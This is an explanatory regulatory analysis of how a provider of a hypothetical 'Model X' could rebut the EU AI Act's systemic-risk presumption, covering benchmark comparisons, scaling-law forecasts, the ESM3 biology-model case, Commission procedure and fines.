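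The provider shouldn't put Model X's scores into this formula, because it dates from early 2025 and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend new tests and thresholds every six months. They would set the threshold between the least capable of the most advanced models and the most capable model outside that group. In Model X's comparison set, that is between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo.

A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. In the paper's data, it captured 69% of the differences between models, and the other 31% came from models being better at some things than at others. Suppose a model scores 50% in four areas and 80% in hacking, while the leaders score 80% in all five. Its average is 56%, 24 points behind the leaders, but it is as good at hacking as they are. If its provider files only the average, the model will look weak to the Commission. In the paper's simplified version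 of the method, the authority could set the weight of each area itself and make hacking count for more.

A general average would be almost meaningless for ESM3, a family of biology models that Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. The company EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. ESM3 handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest, so it can propose proteins that don't exist in nature. Because it doesn't use human language, it would fail every general test described above.

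Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release of the agent, and find that the model might make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They focus on the smallest version because anyone can download it. The larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

Researchers disagree about whether this adds up to a serious danger. Qureshi and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk much, but they argue that easing several steps at once raises the chance of completing the whole chain. To illustrate with made-up figures, if each of the seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 60% roughly doubles the success rate, to about 1.6%.

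Their evidence is much weaker than the argument. They used their own judgement, based on the model's documentation, to rate each step "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely". They ran no benchmark or uplift study, and they acknowledge that the steps leave out practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. If a provider offered ratings like these to prove that its model was harmless, the Commission would have good reason to reject them.

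Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully cover ESM3. The model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. The Commission could still designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, but only if it counts as general-purpose, and it doesn't meet the Commission's indicative criterion because it generates no language, images or video. They would like the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. They also discuss amending the Act and using export controls.

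The published training compute for the smallest version, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, looks wrong. That version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, for which the 6 × P × D formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 165 times less. With 98 billion parameters the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer, so the published figure probably belongs to the largest version. The smallest version, which anyone can download, would then fall below even the 10^23 FLOP in the criterion for general-purpose models, making it still harder to bring under the Act.

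Judging by ESM3, a model above the threshold that was trained mostly on biological data, with some language ability added, could be far behind on every general test and still be the best in the world at designing proteins. Its provider would have to report the biology results separately and address them directly.

### The Code's rule for comparing models

The European Commission comes closest to an official rule for benchmark comparisons in Appendix 2 of the Code, which defines a "similarly safe or safer" model. A provider that shows its model to be similarly safe, for a given risk, to an accepted reference model can skip independent outside testing for that risk. The rule has three conditions:

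- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On the relevant benchmarks, which must be light to run and at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and nothing else, gives reason to expect a material increase in risk.

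The provider must also leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

Meeting this rule doesn't by itself rebut the presumption, because a model can be similarly safe to one of the world's most advanced models and still be in the systemic-risk class. But a provider can use the rule's standard of proof in a rebuttal. Under that standard, the provider has to compare the models separately for each risk and on every relevant score, so a good average can't hide one bad result.

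By that standard, Model X's general score is far below the rival's, even at the cautious end of the interval. Its cyber score is also lower, but the interval includes the possibility that Model X is 8 points better, which is not negligible. A cautious provider would have to run a larger or harder cyber test before claiming that Model X is no better at hacking than its rival.

The Code also limits which models can serve as a reference. The reference model must have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know the model's design, capabilities and safeguards well. The Code presumes that a provider knows its own models this well, along with any model for which it has everything a full assessment would require, including the weights. Competitors' closed models fail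 this condition, and an open-weight model may fail it too if its developer published little else. A rebuttal can't apply the condition as strictly, because the provider has to compare its model with the most advanced ones, most of which are closed. But the condition is a reason to give extra weight to the open models in the comparison set, which the provider can inspect more closely and on which the Commission can repeat every test.

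If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the provider can still use the measurements as evidence for an exemption from the Code's security commitment. The Code exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Model X's general scores against Kimi K3.1 Pro would support that exemption. The commitment ends anyway once the provider publishes Model X's weights.

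## Forecasting capabilities before the model is trained

Model X's provider files in March, before it has a trained model to test, so it has to forecast the benchmark results. The European Commission suggests basing the forecasts on "scaling analyses" (paragraph 35 of the guidelines). In a scaling analysis, developers train several small models, measure how performance improves with compute, and extend the trend to the planned model. Developers can now forecast a model's training loss very accurately. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, and Model X's scores depend mostly on what the provider does after pre-training.

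### How scaling laws work

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what people write.

Loss falls smoothly as models and training data grow. The most common formula for this, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give it in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

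L = E + a/P^m + b/D^n

where L is the loss, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. Developers estimate it, along with a, b, m and n, from small training runs. Compute is proportional to P × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the removable loss, L − E, shrinks in proportion to C^(−mn/(m+n)). If m and n were both 1/3, ten times as much compute would cut the removable loss by about a third.

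The two best-known studies of that choice reached different results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained their early large models on too little data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the difference to methods that mostly distort the results of small models.

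Small models are also very sensitive to their training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings for each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. The problem fades as models grow, but a provider should still report how thoroughly it tuned its pilot runs.

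Careful forecasts of loss can be very accurate. Marin, a team that builds language models in the open, published a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before training it with 10^23 FLOP. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

### From loss to test scores

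The Commission will compare models on what they can do, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. Measuring the loss on different text could reverse which training data looked better.

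Among models with the same pre-training data, loss is much more closely linked to capabilities, and models with the same loss generally have the same capabilities. Pilot runs should therefore use the final data mix. Model X's provider decided late to train on more text, and if the extra text is of a different kind, pilots trained on the original mix are a poor guide to the final model's capabilities.

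In 2022, some researchers reported that abilities can appear suddenly with scale, with small models scoring at chance on tasks where larger ones succeeded. Others argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Later work tied some jumps to particular levels of loss, and a few tasks still have no measure that improves smoothly with scale. It therefore helps to record the probability a model gives to the right answer as well as its score. In Marin's suite, scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP while those probabilities improve steadily.

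How accurate a score forecast is depends on how far it reaches and where the pilots start. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, report one of the better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute, using the formula

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction, C the compute, and A and α are values they estimated for each test. On twelve tests the average error was about two percentage points, although it reached 5.6 on a set of school maths problems. But the largest model they forecast used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit. Model X is 23 times larger than its biggest pilot.

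*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that, instead of using a fixed formula, learned how scores change during training from the records of openly available models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve.

Forecasts go badly wrong when pilot models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a standard curve, fitted to two small models, predicted a score close to 100% for a larger one that actually scored 12%. To avoid this, they make the test easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, measure how its score rises as they reveal more, and fit one formula that relates the score to both compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero then gives a forecast for the original test. This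 cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

Van Adrichem and colleagues concentrated on cases where some of the small models scored near zero, so the 21 points shouldn't be taken as the normal error of a forecast. Model X's pilots score higher than that on the general test, but they may all score zero on hard hacking tasks. In that case the provider should either use hints or admit that it has no useful forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint could replay part of a successful attack and let the model finish it, but they haven't tried this. They also found that one training run per model size isn't enough. With one of their hinting methods, the average error on the Delphi models was 3.3 points when they averaged over several runs and 10.2 points when they used one.

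### A forecast for Model X

Suppose that Model X's provider trains three pilot models and gives each the general test before any post-training. (These results are invented.) The pilots score 15% at 10^22 FLOP, 30% at 10^23 and 45% at 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute has added 15 points, and 2.3 × 10^25 is another 1.36 tenfold increases, so a straight line gives

45 + 15 × 1.36 ≈ 65%

The weakest model in the comparison set scores 81%, which leaves a gap of 16 points.

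The provider also plans some post-training. If that improves the score as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute would, it adds 15 × log10(5), or about 10.5 points. The forecast rises to 76% and the gap shrinks to 5 points, roughly the margin of error for comparing two models on 500 items. The three pilots therefore support a strong case or almost none, depending on how much the provider assumes post-training will help.

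The shape of the curve matters as well. A straight line can't be right everywhere, because it would eventually pass 100%. The table adds an S-shaped curve and the Apple team's formula, all fitted to the same three scores:

| Curve | No gain from post-training | Fivefold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| S-shaped curve | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Krajewski and colleagues' formula | 64% | 72% | 75% |

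With the S-shaped curve and a fivefold gain, Model X matches the 81% rival. The provider can't dismiss that curve as an odd choice, because *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that it works well for post-trained models. The paper used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the estimates from older models also held for newer ones.

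Errors in the pilots' scores become larger errors in the forecast. If the 10^24 pilot had scored 40% because the provider tuned it badly, the straight-line forecast would be 58% instead of 65%. An official should therefore check the largest pilot most closely, since a provider could lower the forecast by tuning only that one badly. Even if the provider tunes every pilot properly, a 500-item test leaves the straight-line forecast uncertain by about 7 points either way.

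### How much post-training is worth

Fivefold is a modest assumption, since Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a central estimate of about tenfold for reasoning training. Epoch AI fitted a curve of score against pre-training compute for one family of models, then used it to estimate how much compute a reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart would have needed to reach the same score. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match OpenAI's o1 on a set of hard science questions. Model X needs a gain of about elevenfold to close the whole 16-point gap on the straight line.

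Epoch AI's estimates of the gain range from 1 to 100, and they are based on a few early models and on guesses about which base model each was built from. Part of the gain comes from letting the model think longer during the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be about threefold from each. If a provider lets its finished model think longer during tests than its pilot models did, its forecast will miss that part of the gain.

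The gain from reasoning differs by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, while maths improved a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast. On MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, models fresh from pre-training already score close to what post-trained models reach. In maths they are far behind, and the highest achievable score kept rising throughout the study. By the end, models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the hardest level of the MATH set, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Forecasts based on knowledge tests are therefore more reliable, but a provider that files only those leaves out the subjects where its model's results are most likely to differ from the forecast.

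A precise forecast of loss isn't enough to forecast capabilities either. The 10^23 FLOP model whose loss Marin predicted well later went through reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. According to the model card *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*, its rate of correct answers rose from about 4% to about 29% during that training.

Model X's provider can best defend its assumption by giving the 10^24 pilot the post-training it plans for Model X and testing the pilot again. If the pilot's score rises from 45% to 48%, the gain is equivalent to 10^(3/15), or about 1.6, times the compute. If it rises to 55%, the gain is equivalent to nearly five times the compute. The pilot may still understate the larger model's gain, because newer models in Zhang and colleagues' data improved on maths mainly at the high end of the compute range.

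The provider, or someone else, can also add to a light programme of post-training later. The provider could add reinforcement learning a month after a favourable decision, although it would then have to notify the Commission again. Once Model X's weights are public, another company could close much of the gap without having to file anything. The reasoning models in Epoch AI's analysis probably took less than 20% more compute than their ordinary counterparts, which is below the one-third mark at which the Commission treats a modifier as a new provider. The provider should expect the Commission to ask for a second forecast that assumes strong post-training, and it is better to include one from the start.

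### The technical facts in paragraph 35

The technical facts that the Commission wants alongside a forecast let an official check whether the forecast is plausible, though few of them are very informative on their own.

- The architecture shows which compute formula applies. It also shows whether the pilots were smaller copies of the planned model. It can't show how good the model will be, because models of similar design differ widely in quality.
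- The number of parameters and the number of training examples together give the compute, which the Commission already has. Their ratio is more informative. Model X will see about 61 tokens per parameter, and Krajewski and colleagues treat about 20 as close to the best use of a given budget. The model is therefore small for its compute, which makes it cheaper to run and costs it some capability, though probably not a year's worth. The pilots should have the same ratio, so the one at 10^24 FLOP would have about 52 billion parameters. Size doesn't rank finished models, though. As Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller model.
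- A description of the data curation, such as light filtering of web text, shows only the likely direction of its effect on capability. To show its size, the provider could train a second pilot on a good public data set with the same compute and compare the scores.
- Training techniques matter most and are hardest to convert into points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a better technique as a shift of the whole curve of capability against compute. The shift can be very large. The company Magic says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its recipe reaches the same loss as leading open-weight models with 15 to 127 times less compute. Estimates for the field are very uncertain. An analysis on the site of the research institute MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, expects the compute needed to match an existing model to fall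 about twentyfold in the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold. Model X's provider should name the techniques it leaves out, above all in reinforcement learning, and say how much compute it will spend on each stage.
- Input and output types can rule out whole groups of tasks. A model that can't read images will fail tests that need them, but this is no evidence that it is weak at writing code or planning an attack.
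- Expected tool use shows under which conditions the forecast should apply. Since users can add tools later, the provider should forecast scores with tools as well as without.
- Expected context length affects scores together with compute, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fits both in one formula for two Llama models. A short context is weak evidence of low capability, because developers can extend it later, as they did with those models.

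If other developers' models trained with about 10^24 FLOP score 60% on the general test and Model X's pilot scores 45%, the provider's recipe is worse than theirs. This comparison is evidence that ties the forecast to a specific characteristic of the model, as Article 52(2) requires.

### Writing a forecast that the Commission can check

Marin's practice of publishing forecasts before the run is a good example to follow, because a published forecast cannot be changed to fit the result. Such forecasts can still underestimate a model. Marin registered a loss of 2.252 for a later run with 10^23 FLOP, and the finished model achieved a lower loss (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). An error in that direction would be a warning for a provider arguing that its model will be weak.

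Model X's provider could improve its forecast before filing by testing the pilots on 2,000 general questions instead of 500. If the scores stay the same and the planned post-training proves to be worth 1.6 times the compute, the forecasts from the three curves, with and without that gain, run from 64% to 74%. Allowing for the remaining error in the pilots' scores widens the range to roughly 61% to 77%. The top of that range is only 4 points below the weakest rival's score, but the provider can defend the range and the Commission can test it.

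The filing should give this range and the test, scaffold and token budget it applies to. It should also state that the forecast assumes the same data mix as the pilots, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total and a fixed amount of compute for reinforcement learning. The provider should attach the pilots' scores, the number of training runs behind each score and the code for the curves, so that readers can rerun the calculation.

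The provider should also name the results that would prove it wrong, and say what it will do in each case:

- The training loss falls clearly below its forecast. This can show up within weeks of the start in April, long before anyone can run the full set of tests, and the provider should then recalculate the expected scores.
- The finished model scores above 77% on the general test. The provider should report this at once and drop the claim that Model X is far behind, unless other tests still show a large gap.
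- The provider changes the data or spends more on post-training than it planned. The forecast then no longer describes the model, even if nobody has tested it yet.

The July result of 62% from the earlier example would fall near the bottom of the forecast range. The provider could then point to a correct forecast, which would make its other claims easier to believe. For the hacking test, it should file a number only if its pilots score clearly above zero. Otherwise, it should give a date for the first real measurement.

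## How the Commission assesses the arguments and what its decision does

Model X's provider files its notification and forecasts in mid-March. The AI Office examines the arguments, and the Commission then accepts or rejects them. Until the Commission decides, the provider must treat Model X as a model with systemic risk, without knowing how long the decision will take.

### From filing to decision

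No regulation lays down a procedure for rebuttals, so providers have to rely mostly on paragraph 36 of the guidelines to know what to expect. If the European Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision letter so that the provider can respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material and business secrets. The Commission gives reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. It bases the rights to respond and to see the file on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration.

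The guidelines don't specify how long the provider has to respond to the draft. Article 94 of the AI Act may set a minimum, because it gives providers of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of the EU's law on product surveillance (Springlex, 2024; *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019). Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to comment before it takes a decision, unless the matter is urgent. It must also state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company which remedies it has and the deadlines for using them.

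The provider has the better argument that Article 18 covers classification, because it applies to "any measure, decision or order" under the EU's harmonised product laws, and the AI Act is one of them. The Commission could object that Article 94 belongs to the Act's enforcement rules and doesn't cover classification. Even if the provider is right, ten working days is half the time that the Code of Practice considers appropriate for most model evaluations. A provider that waits for the draft letter before it runs a missing test will probably be too late.

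In July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for model providers, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), but they cover only model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents if they accept confidentiality terms.

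That kind of access would also be valuable in a rebuttal. The Commission may compare Model X with rivals using confidential information from their developers, and Model X's provider can't contest figures it never sees. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, asked in April for stronger rights of defence in the draft rules, but the final version still doesn't cover rebuttals. The Future of Life Institute commented in November on a different draft, which covers AI systems rather than models.

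Some general provisions of the July rules might still affect a rebuttal. The rules' stated scope is evaluations and fines, but these provisions refer to time limits under the AI Act as a whole, so it is unclear whether they apply to notifications. Under them, a time limit starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. Digital documents need a qualified electronic signature and count as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges them. If the Commission can't open the file or verify the signature, the document doesn't count as received. The provider shouldn't rely on the later start, but it should meet the signature requirement and file a few days early in case something goes wrong.

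### If the Commission stays silent

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on the provider's arguments, and the guidelines don't add one. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to handle a person's affairs "within a reasonable time", which is too vague to plan a product launch around. If the Commission doesn't reply, that doesn't count as acceptance.

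The provider's legal remedy is an action for failure to act, under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It works in steps:

1. The provider formally calls on the Commission to decide. The letter should refer to Article 265 and ask for a specific decision.
2. The Commission has two months to define its position. A reply that it is still looking into the matter normally isn't enough.
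3. If the Commission hasn't defined its position by then, the provider has two further months to bring the case before the General Court, the EU court that hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions.

The court could find the delay unlawful, and the Commission would then have to decide, but the court couldn't accept the rebuttal itself. The Commission would argue that a technical comparison with the world's best models reasonably takes time, particularly if the provider is still sending in test results. A provider that wants a quick answer should avoid sending more results during the assessment, or should state that the Commission can decide on the evidence already filed.

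If training runs at a steady pace, Model X passes 10^25 FLOP about 39 days into its 90-day run, around 10 May. If the Commission accepted the provider's forecasts before then, the provider might never have to meet the extra duties. However, it would have to use those forecasts to persuade officials who can't yet test the model.

### What the provider has to prove

Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the arguments if they are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. The guidelines use different words for the capability ground, where the Commission asks whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption (paragraph 37).

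| | Article 52(3) | Paragraph 37 of the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider attacks | The claim that the model presents systemic risks | The presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities |
| What it has to achieve | Demonstrate that the risks are absent | Manifestly call the presumption into question |
| Where it applies | Both grounds | The capability ground only |
| Evidence that leaves some doubt | Counts against the provider | May be enough, if the doubt about the presumption is obvious |

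Demonstrating something is normally harder than calling its opposite into question. In the invented test results from July, Model X was far behind on the general test even at the cautious end of the interval, but the hacking test was inconclusive. An official could reasonably find that the general result manifestly calls the presumption into question, but could hardly say that the provider has demonstrated the absence of high-impact capabilities in every dangerous area.

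"Manifestly" can also make a case harder to win, because it suggests that the weakness of the presumption must be plain from the filing, without a long investigation. If a provider has to correct for contaminated tests, unequal scaffolds and a disputed scaling curve to show that its model lags, an expert might agree after a year of study that the provider is probably right, but the point still wouldn't be manifest. The test in paragraph 37 therefore favours simple evidence of a large gap, and a provider should put its clearest result first and the corrections in an annex.

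It is unclear how much easier the Commission meant to make rebuttal. In paragraph 34 it describes the same ground as "demonstrating" that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, and an official could read the two paragraphs together and demand proof. According to LexBlog, the General Court has also read similar words in another EU law as requiring "a high degree of plausibility", which is more than raising doubts.

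Article 52(3) joins its two conditions for rejection with "and", which leaves it unclear what happens when the evidence is detailed and reliable but inconclusive. Such arguments are substantiated but don't demonstrate the absence of risk, so the Act, read literally, doesn't require the Commission to reject them. Article 52(2) suggests a stricter reading. It calls for arguments substantiated enough "to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks, which would make the two conditions nearly the same.

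EU courts have held that when the Commission publishes rules for its own practice, it can't depart from them in a single case without good reasons. If an official demands full proof on the capability ground, the provider can therefore cite paragraph 37 of the guidelines. On the risk ground, the provider can rely only on the word "demonstrate" in the Act, which is another reason to prefer the capability ground.

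The burden of proof lies with the provider under both texts. In paragraph 34, the Commission gives the provider the burden of "adducing evidence" against the presumption, so the Commission can reject an unconvincing filing without running any tests. It must still address the evidence it receives and explain why that evidence falls short. If the provider succeeds but the Commission still wants the model in the systemic-risk class, it has to designate the model and justify that decision.

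### How the margin above the threshold counts

The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP (paragraph 39), but it hasn't published a formula or specified what margin would be too large. It describes the margin as one factor alongside benchmark scores, forecasts and anything else that affects capability.

The Commission doesn't describe its method this way, but training compute can be understood as setting a starting estimate that the other evidence has to shift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks, before seeing any scores, that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a 20% chance of being among the most advanced, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP an 80% chance. Both providers then submit test results that would be eight times as likely from a lagging model as from a leading one. The chance falls to about 3% for the smaller model but only to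 33% for the larger one. The same results could therefore be enough to rebut the presumption for one provider and not for the other.

Some of the 2026 leaders used so little compute that Model X's margin isn't small enough to reassure an official on its own, but the margin also isn't large enough to outweigh a gap of 16 months.

If a provider's best estimate of training compute exceeds the threshold by less than the permitted 30% error, the Commission can treat the excess as weak evidence of capability, but it can't consider the model exempt, because the estimate is still above the threshold.

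### What each decision does

Presenting arguments doesn't suspend any duties. If the European Commission rejects the arguments, the rejection only confirms that the provider has been subject to the duties since the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) (paragraph 41). For Model X, that would be around 10 May. The provider would be wise to start complying when the training run begins on 1 April, which the Commission considers the start of the model's lifecycle.

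If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end only when it informs the provider of its decision (paragraph 42). If that happened on 30 September, Model X's provider would have owed the duties for about 143 days, and the Commission could still fine it for breaches during that time. The provider could argue that the duties never existed, because a decision that Model X lacks high-impact capabilities implies that the model never met the condition. The Commission would probably answer that the presumption holds until someone rebuts it.

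| Decision | When the extra duties apply | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the arguments | From the moment the model met the condition | No dedicated procedure |
| Acceptance of the arguments | Until the Commission informs the provider | Changed facts, bad information or a later designation |
| Designation under Article 52(4), based on Annex XIII | From the moment the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment, at the earliest after six months |
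| Designation under Article 52(1), after a failure to notify | From the moment the model met the condition | No dedicated procedure |

The waiting period is a problem for providers of open models. If Model X's provider publishes the weights in July, before the Commission has decided, the open-source exemptions don't apply. If the Commission then rejects its arguments, the weights will already have spread across the internet, and most measures to secure them will be pointless. The provider could delay the release until the Commission decides, but the model would become dated in the meantime.

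After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it becomes known that they will, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then change the acceptance to a rejection. Under the guidelines, the model "becomes" a model with systemic risk at that point, which suggests that the duties don't date back to the original notification.

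For Model X, the relevant facts would include the forecast and its assumptions, so a July score well above the forecast range would clearly be a substantial change. The outcome is less clear if another company downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model until it matches the leading ones. Paragraph 42 could cover a discovery by outsiders that the original model had more ability than its provider managed to bring out, because the paragraph's wording isn't limited to changes the provider makes itself. The provider should ask the Commission to list the decisive facts in its decision, so that both sides know what would reopen the case.

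Even if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, it can later designate the model under Article 52(4), for example because of the model's reach. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (Article 52(6)). If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider's customers will therefore probably learn of the classification.

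### After a failed rebuttal

Under Article 52(5), a provider can request reassessment at the earliest six months after a designation, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. This applies only to models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). A provider whose rebuttal failed has no designation to reassess, because its model was classified by operation of law.

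Suppose the Commission rejects the arguments for Model X and designates another company's model on the same day, and three years later both are far behind the frontier. The other company can ask for reassessment, but Model X's provider has no equivalent right, even though the Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise over time. The legislator may have assumed that models which cross the threshold will be replaced before this matters, but that is a bad assumption for open models, which people may use for years.

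A provider in this position has several options, none of them as good as a right to reassessment:

- It can send new evidence and ask the Commission to revisit its decision. EU courts have accepted in other fields that substantial new facts can justify a fresh examination of a final decision. The Commission has wide freedom to refuse if the facts aren't really new.
- It can argue that Article 52(5) should apply by analogy, since EU law requires equal treatment of comparable cases. The clear reference to paragraph 4 makes this difficult.
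- It can train a new model and notify that one. Renaming Model X or training it further won't help, since it would still count as the same model.
- It can wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

A provider should ask for the conditions for future reassessment that the Service Desk's FAQ allows when the draft decision letter arrives, before the rejection. It could ask, for example, for a review once the model is 18 months behind the frontier on a named index. A provider can also challenge the rejection in court, but only within a short time.

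### How the Commission can check the claims

The Commission can ask the provider questions and reject the arguments if the answers are poor. It also has escalating formal powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. These start with requests for information, like those of August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the rules for such requests. The Commission can demand documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for false answers. The scientific panel can have the Commission send one if it needs the information for its work. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for their answers. For Model X, the Commission might ask for the pilots' training logs or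 the raw outputs from the general test.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may also evaluate a model after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for models classified as having systemic risk. Model X keeps that classification while a rebuttal is pending, so the AI Office could evaluate it for either purpose. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the AI Office could then evaluate the model only to check compliance, which wouldn't obviously allow it to retest the model merely to see whether the model had improved.

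When it evaluates a model, the European Commission may request access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't see how the Commission tests the model. The provider may not impose restrictions that materially hinder the evaluation. An evaluator with the weights could fine-tune Model X to remove refusals and try several scaffolds, which would quickly expose weak elicitation in the provider's own tests. Anyone could do the same once the provider publishes the weights.

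Independent experts may run these evaluations for the Commission. The Commission must consider their ties to any provider, including contracts in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider being evaluated can raise concerns about an expert's independence. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications. A panel member might therefore help to raise an alert about a model and then test it, which a provider could fairly question.

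If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures under *Article 93* of the AI Act. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases, the July 2026 rules let it order interim measures based on a preliminary finding of an infringement, before it opens proceedings for a fine. A provider that ignores its duties because it is sure its rebuttal will succeed could face these measures too.

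### Fines for silence and for bad information

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €40 million in turnover faces a maximum of €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, while a company with €10 billion faces a maximum of €300 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

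Failing to notify a model is a breach of Article 52(1), so it falls under this provision. The designation that follows applies from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider will usually have breached the other duties as well. An unsuccessful rebuttal isn't an infringement. If the provider notified on time, argued honestly and complied while it waited, the only consequence of a rejection is that the duties continue to apply.

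Article 101 also covers a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A provider would be unwise to assume that this excludes a voluntary rebuttal. The phrase appears next to the rule on information requests but isn't expressly limited to them, and the Commission can send a formal request that repeats the questions in the filing. A provider that deliberately tuned its 10^24 FLOP pilot badly would then have to either admit it or lie in a formal answer.

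A forecast isn't misleading just because it turns out to be wrong. Model X's forecast would be misleading if its provider had left out a pilot that scored higher, or had planned more reinforcement learning than it reported. The Commission can ask for the provider's internal planning documents, which could reveal either problem.

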